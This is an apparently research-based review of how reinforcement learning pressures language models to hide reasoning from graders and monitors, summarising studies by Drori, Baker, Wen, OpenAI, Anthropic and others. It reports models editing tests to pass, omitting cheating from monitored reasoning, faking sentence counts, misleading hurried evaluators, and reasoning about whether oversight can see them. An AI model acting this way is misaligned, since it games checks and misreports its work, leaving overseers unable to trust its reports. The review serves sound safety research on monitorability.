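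When the worker does some of both tasks, the best pay per unit of measured performance is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

The numerator is the employer's gain from one more unit of $t_1$, including the effect on $t_2$. The denominator reduces the pay rate when measurement is noisy ($\sigma^2$) and the worker dislikes risk ($r$). Suppose there is no noise and both kinds of effort are worth 1 per unit. If each unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort, the best rate is 0.5. If it adds half a unit, the best rate is 1.5, which is more than the measured task is worth on its own.

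In the extreme case, workers care only about their total effort, not how it is divided among tasks, so any bonus for the measured task draws all their effort there. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage is then best for a home builder if the job is worthless without some unmeasured work, such as attention to detail. This result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. With a fixed wage, the builder is willing to divide that work as the owner prefers.

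*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this theory to AI, where the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent. A language model doesn't get tired, so the analogy holds only if something else, such as a limit on length, makes its "efforts" compete. In the medical rubric runs, each added item made answers more complete and less concise, so those qualities did compete. In writing, unlisted qualities improved, as one would expect if they helped with the listed ones. The good habits a model has before reinforcement learning correspond to the work the builder does willingly, and they are more likely to survive when the reward is weak relative to the reference penalty.

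### Attributes missing from the reward

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) assume that all the attributes of the world that people value use up a shared resource, so reducing one always makes room to increase another. The reward includes only some of these attributes. They prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimizer could reduce an omitted attribute further and use the freed resource to increase the reward.

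They illustrate the model with a content recommender whose four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The true value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the reward counts only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero. With invented starting values, optimization could go like this:

| | Each rewarded attribute | Each omitted attribute | Reward | True value |
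|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true value rises before it falls, so early improvement doesn't show that an incomplete reward is safe. The final loss is modest here because the omitted attributes can't fall below zero, and an attribute's minimum can even be acceptable.

The loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can get bad enough and if, for any level of value, the achievable states that people value at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, the second condition means that any change to the world, pushed far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable. It fits cases where, as a rewarded attribute increases, each unit of the resource spent on it brings less benefit.

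Holding the omitted attributes fixed would prevent the damage, because any increase in the reward would then be a real improvement. But it could also block progress. In the example, the omitted attributes start with 98 of the 100 units, so the rewarded pair has no room to grow.

The other remedy is to revise the reward during optimization. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend rewarding the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of the resource. In the example, those are revenue and engagement quality. The developer should reward these two until all four attributes reach 5, then stop. This guarantees improvement only if the optimizer doesn't waste resources and the developer checks in before the optimizer has moved far. If the optimizer might waste resources, the developer can rule out a loss only by turning the system off at once.

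Rezaei and colleagues' growing rubrics resemble this remedy because each revision responds to the policy's current behavior. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the developer sees the whole state before each revision. A developer who sees only clean results has no reason to add a criterion against concealed failures.

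## Does pressure on the judged part reach the unjudged part?

A developer who sees only clean results could look for concealed failures in the model's reasoning, if training hasn't affected it. But training on the answer can change the reasoning through spillover, even when the reasoning isn't judged. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained models with a penalty on the answer alone, and whatever they penalized tended to disappear from the reasoning too.

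### Two routes from the answer to the reasoning

As before, $x$ is the prompt, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer. Let $T$ be the reward for doing the task, and let $C(y)$ be a penalty that depends only on the answer, such as 1 point for mentioning a forbidden shortcut. The policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[(T - C(y))\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\right)\right]$$

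There are two gradients inside because the probability of the whole output is the probability of the reasoning times the probability of the answer given that reasoning. Multiplying out, the penalty contributes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[C(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\right] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[C(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\right]$$

The first term makes penalized answers less likely after any given reasoning, as the developer wants. But it does so by changing $\theta$, which the model also uses to write its reasoning. If $u$ is the small change in the parameters, the log-probability of a reasoning text $z'$ changes by about $u \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z' \mid x)$, which need not be zero. An update that makes a word unlikely in answers will probably make it less likely in reasoning too. Drori and colleagues call this *parametric* spillover.

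The second term acts on the reasoning directly. Averaging over the answers that could follow a given piece of reasoning turns it into

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[c(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\right], \qquad c(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[C(y) \mid x, z\right]$$

so each piece of reasoning pays the penalty that its answers can expect. This is *conditional* spillover. Suppose the model gets an answer from a hint, and mentioning the hint in the answer costs 1 point. If the answer mentions the hint 80% of the time after reasoning that mentions it, and 20% of the time otherwise, then mentioning the hint in the reasoning costs 0.6 points on average, even though no grader reads the reasoning.

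The pressure through this second route disappears if the model learns to leave the hint out of its answers whatever its reasoning contains, because $c(z)$ is then the same for all reasoning. How much the reasoning changes therefore depends partly on whether the model first learns to omit the hint from its answers even when its reasoning mentions it, or to stop mentioning it in its reasoning.

A reference penalty would limit conditional spillover but not prevent it. At the optimum described earlier, each answer keeps the same mix of reasoning behind it as in the reference model, but training changes which answers the model gives. With the percentages above, if the reference model's reasoning mentioned the hint half the time, only 20% of its clean answers followed such reasoning. If training leaves only clean answers, mentions of the hint in the reasoning fall from 50% to 20%.

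This complicates a common argument for trusting ungraded reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that training effectively searches for the reasoning that best helps the model reach a high-reward answer, so the reasoning should contain the thinking that matters. That is right if reward depends only on solving the problem, but if the answer also has to look innocent, the most useful reasoning may be reasoning that looks innocent too.

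### Three tests of spillover

Drori and colleagues tested this in three artificial settings, averaging each result over ten runs. In each setting, the training reward was the task reward plus a penalty for something in the answer. They applied the same check to the reasoning but never trained on the result.

In the first setting, Qwen3-8B had to solve a text puzzle and pass its solution to a Python script in a terminal. The correct solution was randomized and stored as a variable in the script, so reading the script was the only reliable way to get it. One version of the penalty looked for the word "verifier", the prompt's name for the script. Another used a language model to judge whether the answer mentioned reading the script's code. With either penalty, Qwen3-8B nearly always submitted the right solution, so it must have kept reading the script, but its reasoning mentioned this less often.

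The group's earlier *Research note* describes a similar setting with the smaller Qwen3-4B. With the judge penalty, the model usually read the script and claimed in the same turn that it couldn't. The penalized runs lasted only 10,000 episodes and passed 82.6% of the time on average, 11 percentage points less often than the unpenalized ones. This kind of hiding may lower the pass rate less with longer training, since a single run of 40,000 episodes passed 87% of the time. In that run, the judge's score for talk of reading the script in the reasoning fell to 0.05. The effect was easy to find, as the first two words or phrases that the researchers tried penalizing both produced it, although the judge took a few attempts to get working.

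The second setting is less clear. Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial of degree 4 to 8, and was penalized if its answer contained the fully expanded derivative. The derivative of $x^2(x-3)^2$, for example, can be expanded to $4x^3 - 18x^2 + 18x$ and then factored, or the product rule gives $2x(x-3)^2 + 2x^2(x-3)$, which simplifies to $2x(x-3)(2x-3)$ without the expanded form appearing. The prompt included worked examples of the product rule, but the model didn't use it before training. After training with the penalty on the answer, the expanded derivative disappeared from the reasoning too.

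That is spillover, but it isn't obfuscation if the model no longer writes the expanded derivative anywhere. Writing it down is the "bad behavior" in this setting, so without it there is no bad behavior for a monitor to miss. Drori and colleagues concede this and now treat the polynomials as a case where pressure on the answer greatly changed how the model reasoned, rather than a case of hidden misbehavior. The change is still unwanted for a developer who wants the reasoning to stay as it was, but it is much milder than hidden misbehavior.

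The third setting has no such ambiguity. Qwen3-4B got questions whose correct answers were randomized, each with a hint that revealed the answer, for example by attributing it to the user's professor. Since the answer was random, the model could score well only by using the hint. When a judge penalized answers that mentioned the hint, the model kept using it but mentioned it much less often in its reasoning as well as in its answers.

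The model didn't need to write out the part that disappeared in any of these settings. It can copy an answer from a hint without first writing that it will. Drori and colleagues say their results are compatible with earlier work in which obfuscation didn't seem to occur when the task required the reasoning. They mostly saw models omit optional steps, along with some reasoning that described one method when the model had clearly used another. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what a model writes when it doesn't have to than of whether it could carry out a long and difficult plan without writing out its reasoning.

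### Separate models and targeted rewards

The derivation suggests one remedy for each route. The first, called mind and face, has one model write the reasoning and another write the answer. The two models share no parameters, so a habit the answer model learns can't carry over to the reasoning model. The idea comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who originally called it "Shoggoth + Face".

This doesn't close the conditional route, because the model that writes the reasoning still earns more when the answers that follow are clean. The other remedy, reward targeting, leaves the penalty out of the reasoning's credit. Suppose two attempts at a question with a hint both get the right answer, for 1 point, and mentioning the hint in the answer costs 1 point:

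| | Total reward | Ordinary advantage, all tokens | Targeted advantage, reasoning | Targeted advantage, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint in both parts | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Mentions the hint in neither part | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

Reward targeting is less drastic than masking the reasoning, because the reasoning still gets credit for solving the task. Here the task rewards are equal, so the reasoning isn't pushed in either direction. But the reasoning and the judged output still share parameters, so both remedies are needed to block both routes by which pressure on the output can reach the reasoning.

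The combination worked in two settings out of three. In the terminal setting, it removed the spillover entirely and kept the training reward high. In the polynomial setting, it restored most of the expanded derivatives in the reasoning at the same training reward. In the hint setting, the reasoning mentioned the hint about as often as it had without any penalty, but the training reward was close to zero. Because that reward is a sum, the model may have stopped giving the right answer, or it may have given the right answer and kept mentioning the hint, but the training failed in either case. Using just one of the remedies also kept the hint visible to the monitor and lowered the reward. The earlier *Research note* tried separate models alone, in a puzzle where the answer had to avoid the word "detector". They sometimes preserved the word in the reasoning, but the results varied a lot between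 runs.

Reward targeting also requires separate rewards for the task and for how the answer looks, which the experiments have by design but developers may not have in practice. A reward model trained on human preferences gives a single number for correctness, tone and safety together, so there is no separate penalty to subtract. A developer would have to train separate scorers first or withhold the whole score from the reasoning, which has the same drawback as masking.

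### Spillover on tasks the model never saw

*Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen tasks* suggests that spillover also affects tasks without the penalty, so a developer couldn't safely exempt some tasks and rely on the reasoning there. It trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with leaked information, such as a grader's incorrect scores or the user's own belief about the answer. The models were instructed in the system prompt to ignore the leak but rewarded for answers that followed it. After reasoning, they wrote a short summary for the user, and another language model penalized summaries that revealed the use of the leak.

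There were four such kinds of question. Each run trained a model on three of them, mixed with 800 ordinary questions, then tested it on the fourth and on medical questions in which the user states a dangerous false belief. On both, models exploited the leak and did not mention this in their reasoning, although training had never penalized the reasoning on any task. In one medical example, the model feigned confusion in its reasoning about basic first aid for burns, then settled on essential oils, the treatment the user preferred. Other reasoning was vacuous, such as comments on the syntax of the question. Some looked normal but never mentioned the leak, which is presumably the hardest kind to catch.

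It is hard to say how often this happens, because the published curves are the clearest examples from four runs and the penalty on summaries was stricter than the study's penalty on reasoning. The leaks also sat between special tags during training, so a model could have learned a narrow rule about tags. Models trained with a penalty on the reasoning itself still obfuscated on two of the four held-out kinds of question when tested without the tags. As in the experiments by Drori and colleagues, the model also didn't need its reasoning to exploit the leak.

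These are small models in settings built to show the effect, with a penalty aimed directly at disclosure. Guan and colleagues found no material loss of monitorability from OpenAI's large training runs, where rewards for answers were presumably much more varied. Spillover is clearly possible when only the answer is judged, but nobody has yet measured how much of it ordinary training produces.

### Reasoning that graders saw by accident

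Measuring it in production models is harder because reward code could read some of the reasoning that was meant to go unjudged. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic said a technical error had exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to reward code in about 8% of episodes. In some cases the code included preference models, which could have lowered an output's score because of its reasoning. The error was confined to computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Redwood Research gives the 8% figure for all three models. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi cites the next model's system card as reporting the same error in 7.8% of episodes.

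Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It did measure several related abilities:

- Replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase didn't hurt its performance, so in that domain it wasn't relying on a code that people can't read.
- In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the ability to control what the reasoning contains.
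- On a second test of secret side tasks, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting.

None of these tests isolates the effect of the error. Mythos Preview is more capable than its predecessors, and that alone could explain the rise on SHADE-Arena. According to thezvi, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also had the error, but their rates were 0–1.5% and 1.5–2%, which also suggests that something other than the error could explain the rise. To find out what the exposure did, Anthropic would need a similar model trained without it.

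Anthropic also names two ways in which pressure could have reached the reasoning without any error. First, Mythos Preview occasionally writes text that resembles its private reasoning in the part of the output the user sees. That text is judged during training, and the effect may carry over to the real reasoning and make the model less likely to state secrets there. This would be the parametric route in a production model, though Anthropic presents it as a possibility, not a finding. Second, Mythos Preview first learned to reason by imitating transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some models further back in that chain had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, and later models could have kept the habit after the incentive was gone.

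Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guesses that such indirect pressure matters more than the accidents. He thinks Claude models put noticeably less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's models do, largely because Claude models don't distinguish strongly between the reasoning and the answer. His guess fits the mechanism that Drori and colleagues describe.

The accidents still reflect badly on Anthropic's procedures. A separate error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of its training, and the company had also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because it hadn't decided whether to avoid this. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken a few person-hours. With 8% of episodes exposed, someone reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would have had a more than 99.9% chance of seeing at least one exposed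 episode. The same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of catching the smaller Opus 4.6 error, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000.

### OpenAI's investigation and its limits

Redwood Research, when it criticized Anthropic, praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built a system to automatically detect when reasoning had been graded, ran it on past training runs, and found that some graders for recent models had read the chain of thought. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, where such a grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories, and GPT-5.4 Instant.

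OpenAI went further than Anthropic in looking for damage. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured difference in the rewards they gave. It also tracked its monitorability score, a measure Guan and colleagues had developed, and found it fairly constant over the affected stages of training. The score was again unaffected when OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but it didn't repeat the Thinking model's training. It also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning, to see how much grading it takes to change various properties of a chain of thought. All but one of these experiments used more graded samples than any released model had received, and they didn't produce the changes OpenAI was looking for. OpenAI concluded that the accidents were unlikely to have had a substantial effect.

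Redwood Research reviewed a draft before publication and mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about effects too small or narrow for these measurements to detect.

OpenAI's baseline for comparing graders was how often those without access to the reasoning disagreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If they disagree 3% of the time, say, a further 1% of disagreement caused by reading the reasoning could pass unnoticed. In a training run of perhaps ten trillion tokens, with 1.5% of trajectories affected, 1% of those trajectories would still come to 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more training than most published experiments on this question have used.

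The review also gives an example of a narrow effect. Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. Training could then teach the model to stop mentioning this wish without changing the rest of its reasoning, so the monitorability score would stay the same. Such trajectories would make up 1.5 in 100,000 of the total (the review mistakenly gives 1.5 in 10,000). The corrected figure makes the scenario somewhat less worrying but doesn't rule it out, because such runs involve so much training. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered the scenario unlikely but couldn't share the reason.

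The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the accidents had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or something similarly concerning. Even if they had, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, because the model would need to think about what it was doing. But developers would have lost an early sign that the model had bad aims, and later models trained on its outputs might also leave such aims unmentioned.

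The verdict also depends on how a reader treats what OpenAI left out. The review finds OpenAI's case very reasonable on the most charitable assumptions, somewhat weaker if one ignores claims made without evidence, and "absolutely not convincing" to someone who assumes that OpenAI chose what to report in order to reassure. It would help a lot if OpenAI reported the average difference that seeing the reasoning makes to a grader's reward, divided by how much rewards vary overall.

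Redwood Research warns against concentrating on accidents in which a grader sees the reasoning, because spillover from ordinary training on answers could plausibly affect the reasoning more than the small amount of accidental grading does. The warning seems right, since a company can fix the bugs that cause these accidents but has to keep judging answers.

### Rewarding an honest report separately

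Another option is to accept that the answer will be under pressure to look good and ask for the truth in a separate output. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to write a confession after its answer. The confession lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score does not affect the answer's reward, so the model loses no reward by admitting to a violation and gains some for honesty.

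If $c$ is the confession, $H(c)$ its score and $R(y)$ the answer's reward, the rule amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + H(c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)\right]$$

Here $y$ stands for everything the model wrote before the confession. Reward targeting applies in both directions, so the answer gets no credit for being easy to confess, and the confession gets none for making the answer look better. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained on confessions 25% of the time, and in those cases the model did the task but was trained only for the confession.

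In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model decides in its reasoning that exact counts are hard and that it will approximate. It then writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the true count. OpenAI describes this as an attempt to trick the grader. In the confession, the model reports that it didn't meet the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. This is apparently a share of all responses, not just those that broke instructions. If the model misbehaved half the time, about one violation in eleven went unconfessed. Most of these failures to confess came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions also remained effective when the model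 answered without a chain of thought, so the method could still help if reasoning becomes unreadable.

The most relevant experiment for spillover used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to fool this judge with its answers, whose scores rose while a stronger evaluator found them getting worse. Its confessions, however, became more accurate, and by the end it confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it hadn't complied. If the habit of deceiving the judge had carried over through the shared parameters, the confessions should have become less accurate.

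So parametric spillover isn't inevitable, or at least other pressure can outweigh it. The confession had its own reward for candor, which ungraded reasoning lacks. OpenAI thinks this reward works even when nobody can check what the model did, because giving a truthful account with evidence is usually easier than inventing a coherent false one. That is plausible for a miscounted sentence, but less obviously true when a capable model has concealed something the judge can't look up, since a flat denial might be both easy and convincing. A judge that rewards admissions could also teach a model to confess to things it didn't do, and a high rate of confession after real violations doesn't rule that out.

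Confessions don't prevent misbehavior, since the answer's reward is unchanged. They also cover only what the model recognizes as a violation. OpenAI used relatively little computation and data, and it still plans to test whether confessions stay honest under much longer training.

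## Do models move substance to where no one looks?

The idea that training pushes problems out of an evaluator's sight combines three separate claims. *Drift* means unjudged content changes because nothing in the reward constrains it. *Omission* means the model stops mentioning something in judged content that would lose reward, but continues the behavior behind it. *Relocation* means the model moves substance, such as a plan or the working for a problem, from a part that evaluators inspect to one they don't.

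Drift is the easiest to establish, because researchers only have to observe unjudged text changing over training in ways that earn no reward. The illegible reasoning of models such as R1-Zero is fairly good evidence of drift. To establish omission, researchers have to measure the behavior without relying on what the model writes about it. They also need a comparison run without the penalty, because the model might have left the subject out anyway.

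Relocation requires an experiment that changes which part evaluators inspect. Finding something bad in an uninspected part isn't enough, since it may have been there all along. Suppose a coding model that cheats announces its plan in its reasoning 40% of the time and in its code comments 40% of the time. Researchers train one copy against a monitor that reads only the reasoning and another against a monitor that reads only the comments. If both copies go on cheating as before, the results might look like this, with invented numbers:

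| | Monitor reads the reasoning | Monitor reads the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Reasoning 30%, comments 30% | Reasoning 30%, comments 30% |
| Omission | Reasoning 5%, comments 40% | Reasoning 40%, comments 5% |
| Relocation | Reasoning 5%, comments 75% | Reasoning 75%, comments 5% |

Only relocation raises the figure for the part that the monitor doesn't read. Spillover would lower it.

### Training against a monitor

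OpenAI's advice against grading reasoning rests on experiments that Baker, Huizinga and colleagues published in March 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. While OpenAI was training a frontier reasoning model, two exploits spread to nearly all of its coding environments. The researchers could find both afterwards with a simple text search, so they could measure how often GPT-4o had caught them. It caught 95% when it could read the model's reasoning, actions and outputs, and 60% when it could read only the actions and outputs. For one of the exploits, the rates were 93% and 40%.

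They then trained a less advanced model on coding tasks where it could edit the tests, although its prompt included an instruction not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test with the model's edits in place but failed at least one after they undid those edits. This measure misses other ways to cheat, but it doesn't depend on anything the model writes about its intentions.

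In the baseline run, the model earned its reward by passing the tests. It cheated more and more, and its reasoning showed this openly. By halfway through training, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost all of the cheating. In the other run, a solution also had to get past this monitor to earn the reward.

At first, the extra requirement helped. The model wrote more genuine solutions than the baseline and cheated no more often. Later in training it still did better than the baseline on both counts, but it cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. The model's reasoning read like ordinary debugging, and then the model changed a test to make it pass.

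The monitor worked better as a filter than as a reward. Baker and colleagues let each model make up to 32 attempts at a task and took the first one the monitor accepted. With the baseline model, accepted solutions rarely involved cheating, although midway through training the model often produced nothing acceptable in 32 attempts. With the model trained against the monitor, cheating among accepted solutions began to rise quickly about a quarter of the way through training. Getting no acceptable solution is a much better failure than accepting cheating, because the developer at least knows that something is wrong.

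This is strong evidence of omission because the experiment included an independent measure of cheating and a comparison run in which the model kept stating its plans. It isn't evidence of relocation, because the cheating was in the model's edits from the start and nothing suggests that the missing plans turned up somewhere else. Baker and colleagues point out that such simple cheating could get past the monitor only because it never read the edits. A third run, with a monitor that read the edits and ignored the reasoning, would have come closer to testing relocation.

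Baker and colleagues also describe a weaker pressure that could resemble relocation. During the frontier run, OpenAI used the monitor's reports to decide which loopholes to investigate and repair. If a developer repairs only the loopholes that a monitor reports, the exploits that a model uses without writing about them keep earning reward. Over time, a growing share of the remaining cheating would go unmentioned, even though no output had moved anything out of the monitor's view. They found no evidence that this had happened.

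### Evaluators with little time

An older experiment used real people as evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot responses.

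The reward for programs is more relevant to unjudged content. In a pilot study, people checked a program by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest of the roughly 34 tests for its problem. The other tests did not affect the reward.

Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program.

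| | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three rows, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. They didn't try less hard. On programs, for example, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

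Training changed the wrong outputs in ways that helped them pass a quick check. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Arguments for wrong answers contained fewer contradictions and more convincing invented evidence. These results, measured with human evaluators, are much like the deceptive inflation that the theory of partly informed evaluators predicts.

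The results don't show whether the errors moved from the simple tests to the other 32, because training may have removed errors from the simple cases and left the rest alone. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, against 58.3% for the untrained model's. This suggests that the unchecked part can get worse, but it is a single pair of programs. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, wrong outputs misled people far less often. That reward checked more of the output instead of a different part, so it didn't test whether errors move. They could have tested this by rewarding a different pair of tests and looking for new errors in the simple cases.

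The models had 7 billion parameters and are now old, but the result is still a good reason to distrust approval from people in a hurry, as developers who spot-check a few outputs usually are.

### Rules that a model follows but doesn't state

A model may leave something out of its reasoning even when including it would not lower the reward. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model to approve or reject loan applications. The prompt asked it to reason first about whether the applicant would repay. In the main experiment, the right recommendation was always to approve Canadians and reject Americans, a rule the prompt didn't mention. A right recommendation earned 2 points, and the correct format and a valid answer earned up to 1 more. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

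The model learned the rule within about 150 updates and then followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, barely up from 42.8% before training, and mostly where it restated the application.

What changed was how the reasoning treated everything else. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, expenses exceeded income by $1,090. For the Canadian this was a minor concern, and for the American it was a sign of financial strain. To find out whether this reasoning mattered, the researchers took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning as it was and had the model give its recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. So the written reasoning mostly did determine the decision,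 and a reader could have predicted the verdict from it but not the real reason for it. (The similar loan model mentioned earlier could mostly do without its reasoning, but a model may know the rule and still go along with a written argument when there is one.)

The likely explanation is that if the model never cites nationality before training, the reward has no such reasoning to reinforce. The training also used a reference penalty, with $\beta = 0.04$, which would have favored the chat model's original behavior. The study found a related pattern with rules based on other attributes, such as age, education and income. The model usually came to cite an attribute more often if citing it had tended to go with right answers before training, and less often if it had tended to go with wrong ones. These changes were small compared with the change in the decisions.

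This is omission without concealment, so a model's silence alone is poor evidence that it is hiding something. The coding experiment can support the conclusion that a model hid its cheating because the baseline model kept announcing it. The loan study is also limited because it used one small chat model, whose earlier training had probably discouraged it from openly judging people by nationality. The model that checked the reasoning also had trouble deciding what counts as using an attribute, particularly when the reasoning listed several.

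### Reasoning about graders

A model can learn to move substance to where graders don't look without any information about what they can see, because trial and error favors whatever arrangement of the text earns more reward. But a model that uses such information could adapt to a new kind of inspection without being trained on it, which would be a much harder problem for developers.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied this question in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. The study followed part of the training of o3, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model. This part was meant to improve capabilities and came before any safety training.

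In alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training contained no alignment tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose in capability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one scenario metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

Some of this reasoning was about what other people could see. In one scenario, the instructions prohibited using code for intermediate calculations. The model considered whether anyone could tell if it did, concluded that they could, and decided to obey. In another, it considered whether a hidden check would compare its private answers with those it gave to a safety board. The researchers selected these examples, and reasoning about oversight doesn't necessarily control what a model does. In the safety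 board scenario, such reasoning became more common over training, but the rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change.

The effects of safety training are harder to interpret. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses to 2.7% after the training, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or still reasons about the grader without writing it down. In a scenario where a high test score would stop the model from being deployed, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Metagaming seems rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

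### Giving models opposite beliefs

A more direct way to find out whether a model's beliefs about graders matter is to change those beliefs and see whether its behavior changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. They fine-tuned models on thousands of synthetic memos, articles and papers that treated a grader's preference as an established fact, because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. The documents described what graders reward but never how an AI responds, so the models had no behavior to imitate.

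A single belief would give an ambiguous result. A model that learns that graders like a certain coding style may adopt it to please the graders, or it may infer that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another party, such as users or the developer's leadership, and trained two copies of the model with the preferences reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy's outputs show feature $f$, the measure is

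$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $G_f$ means that the grader prefers $f$ and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the other party prefers the opposite. The result is positive if the model tends to side with the grader.

In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish a coding task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of cases in which each copy broke its promise, for an early and a late version of o3 from the same stage of training:

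| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same thing happened in a second test, about falsifying reports. Højmark and colleagues compared four versions of the model on neutral questions of coding style, using 14 sets of tasks. On average, the model sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, while its preferences between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. So the later versions weren't just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

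They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one question of style, the gap in the grader's favor was 33 points for an ordinary open-weight OpenAI model and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For the other pair, based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 2 and 15 points.

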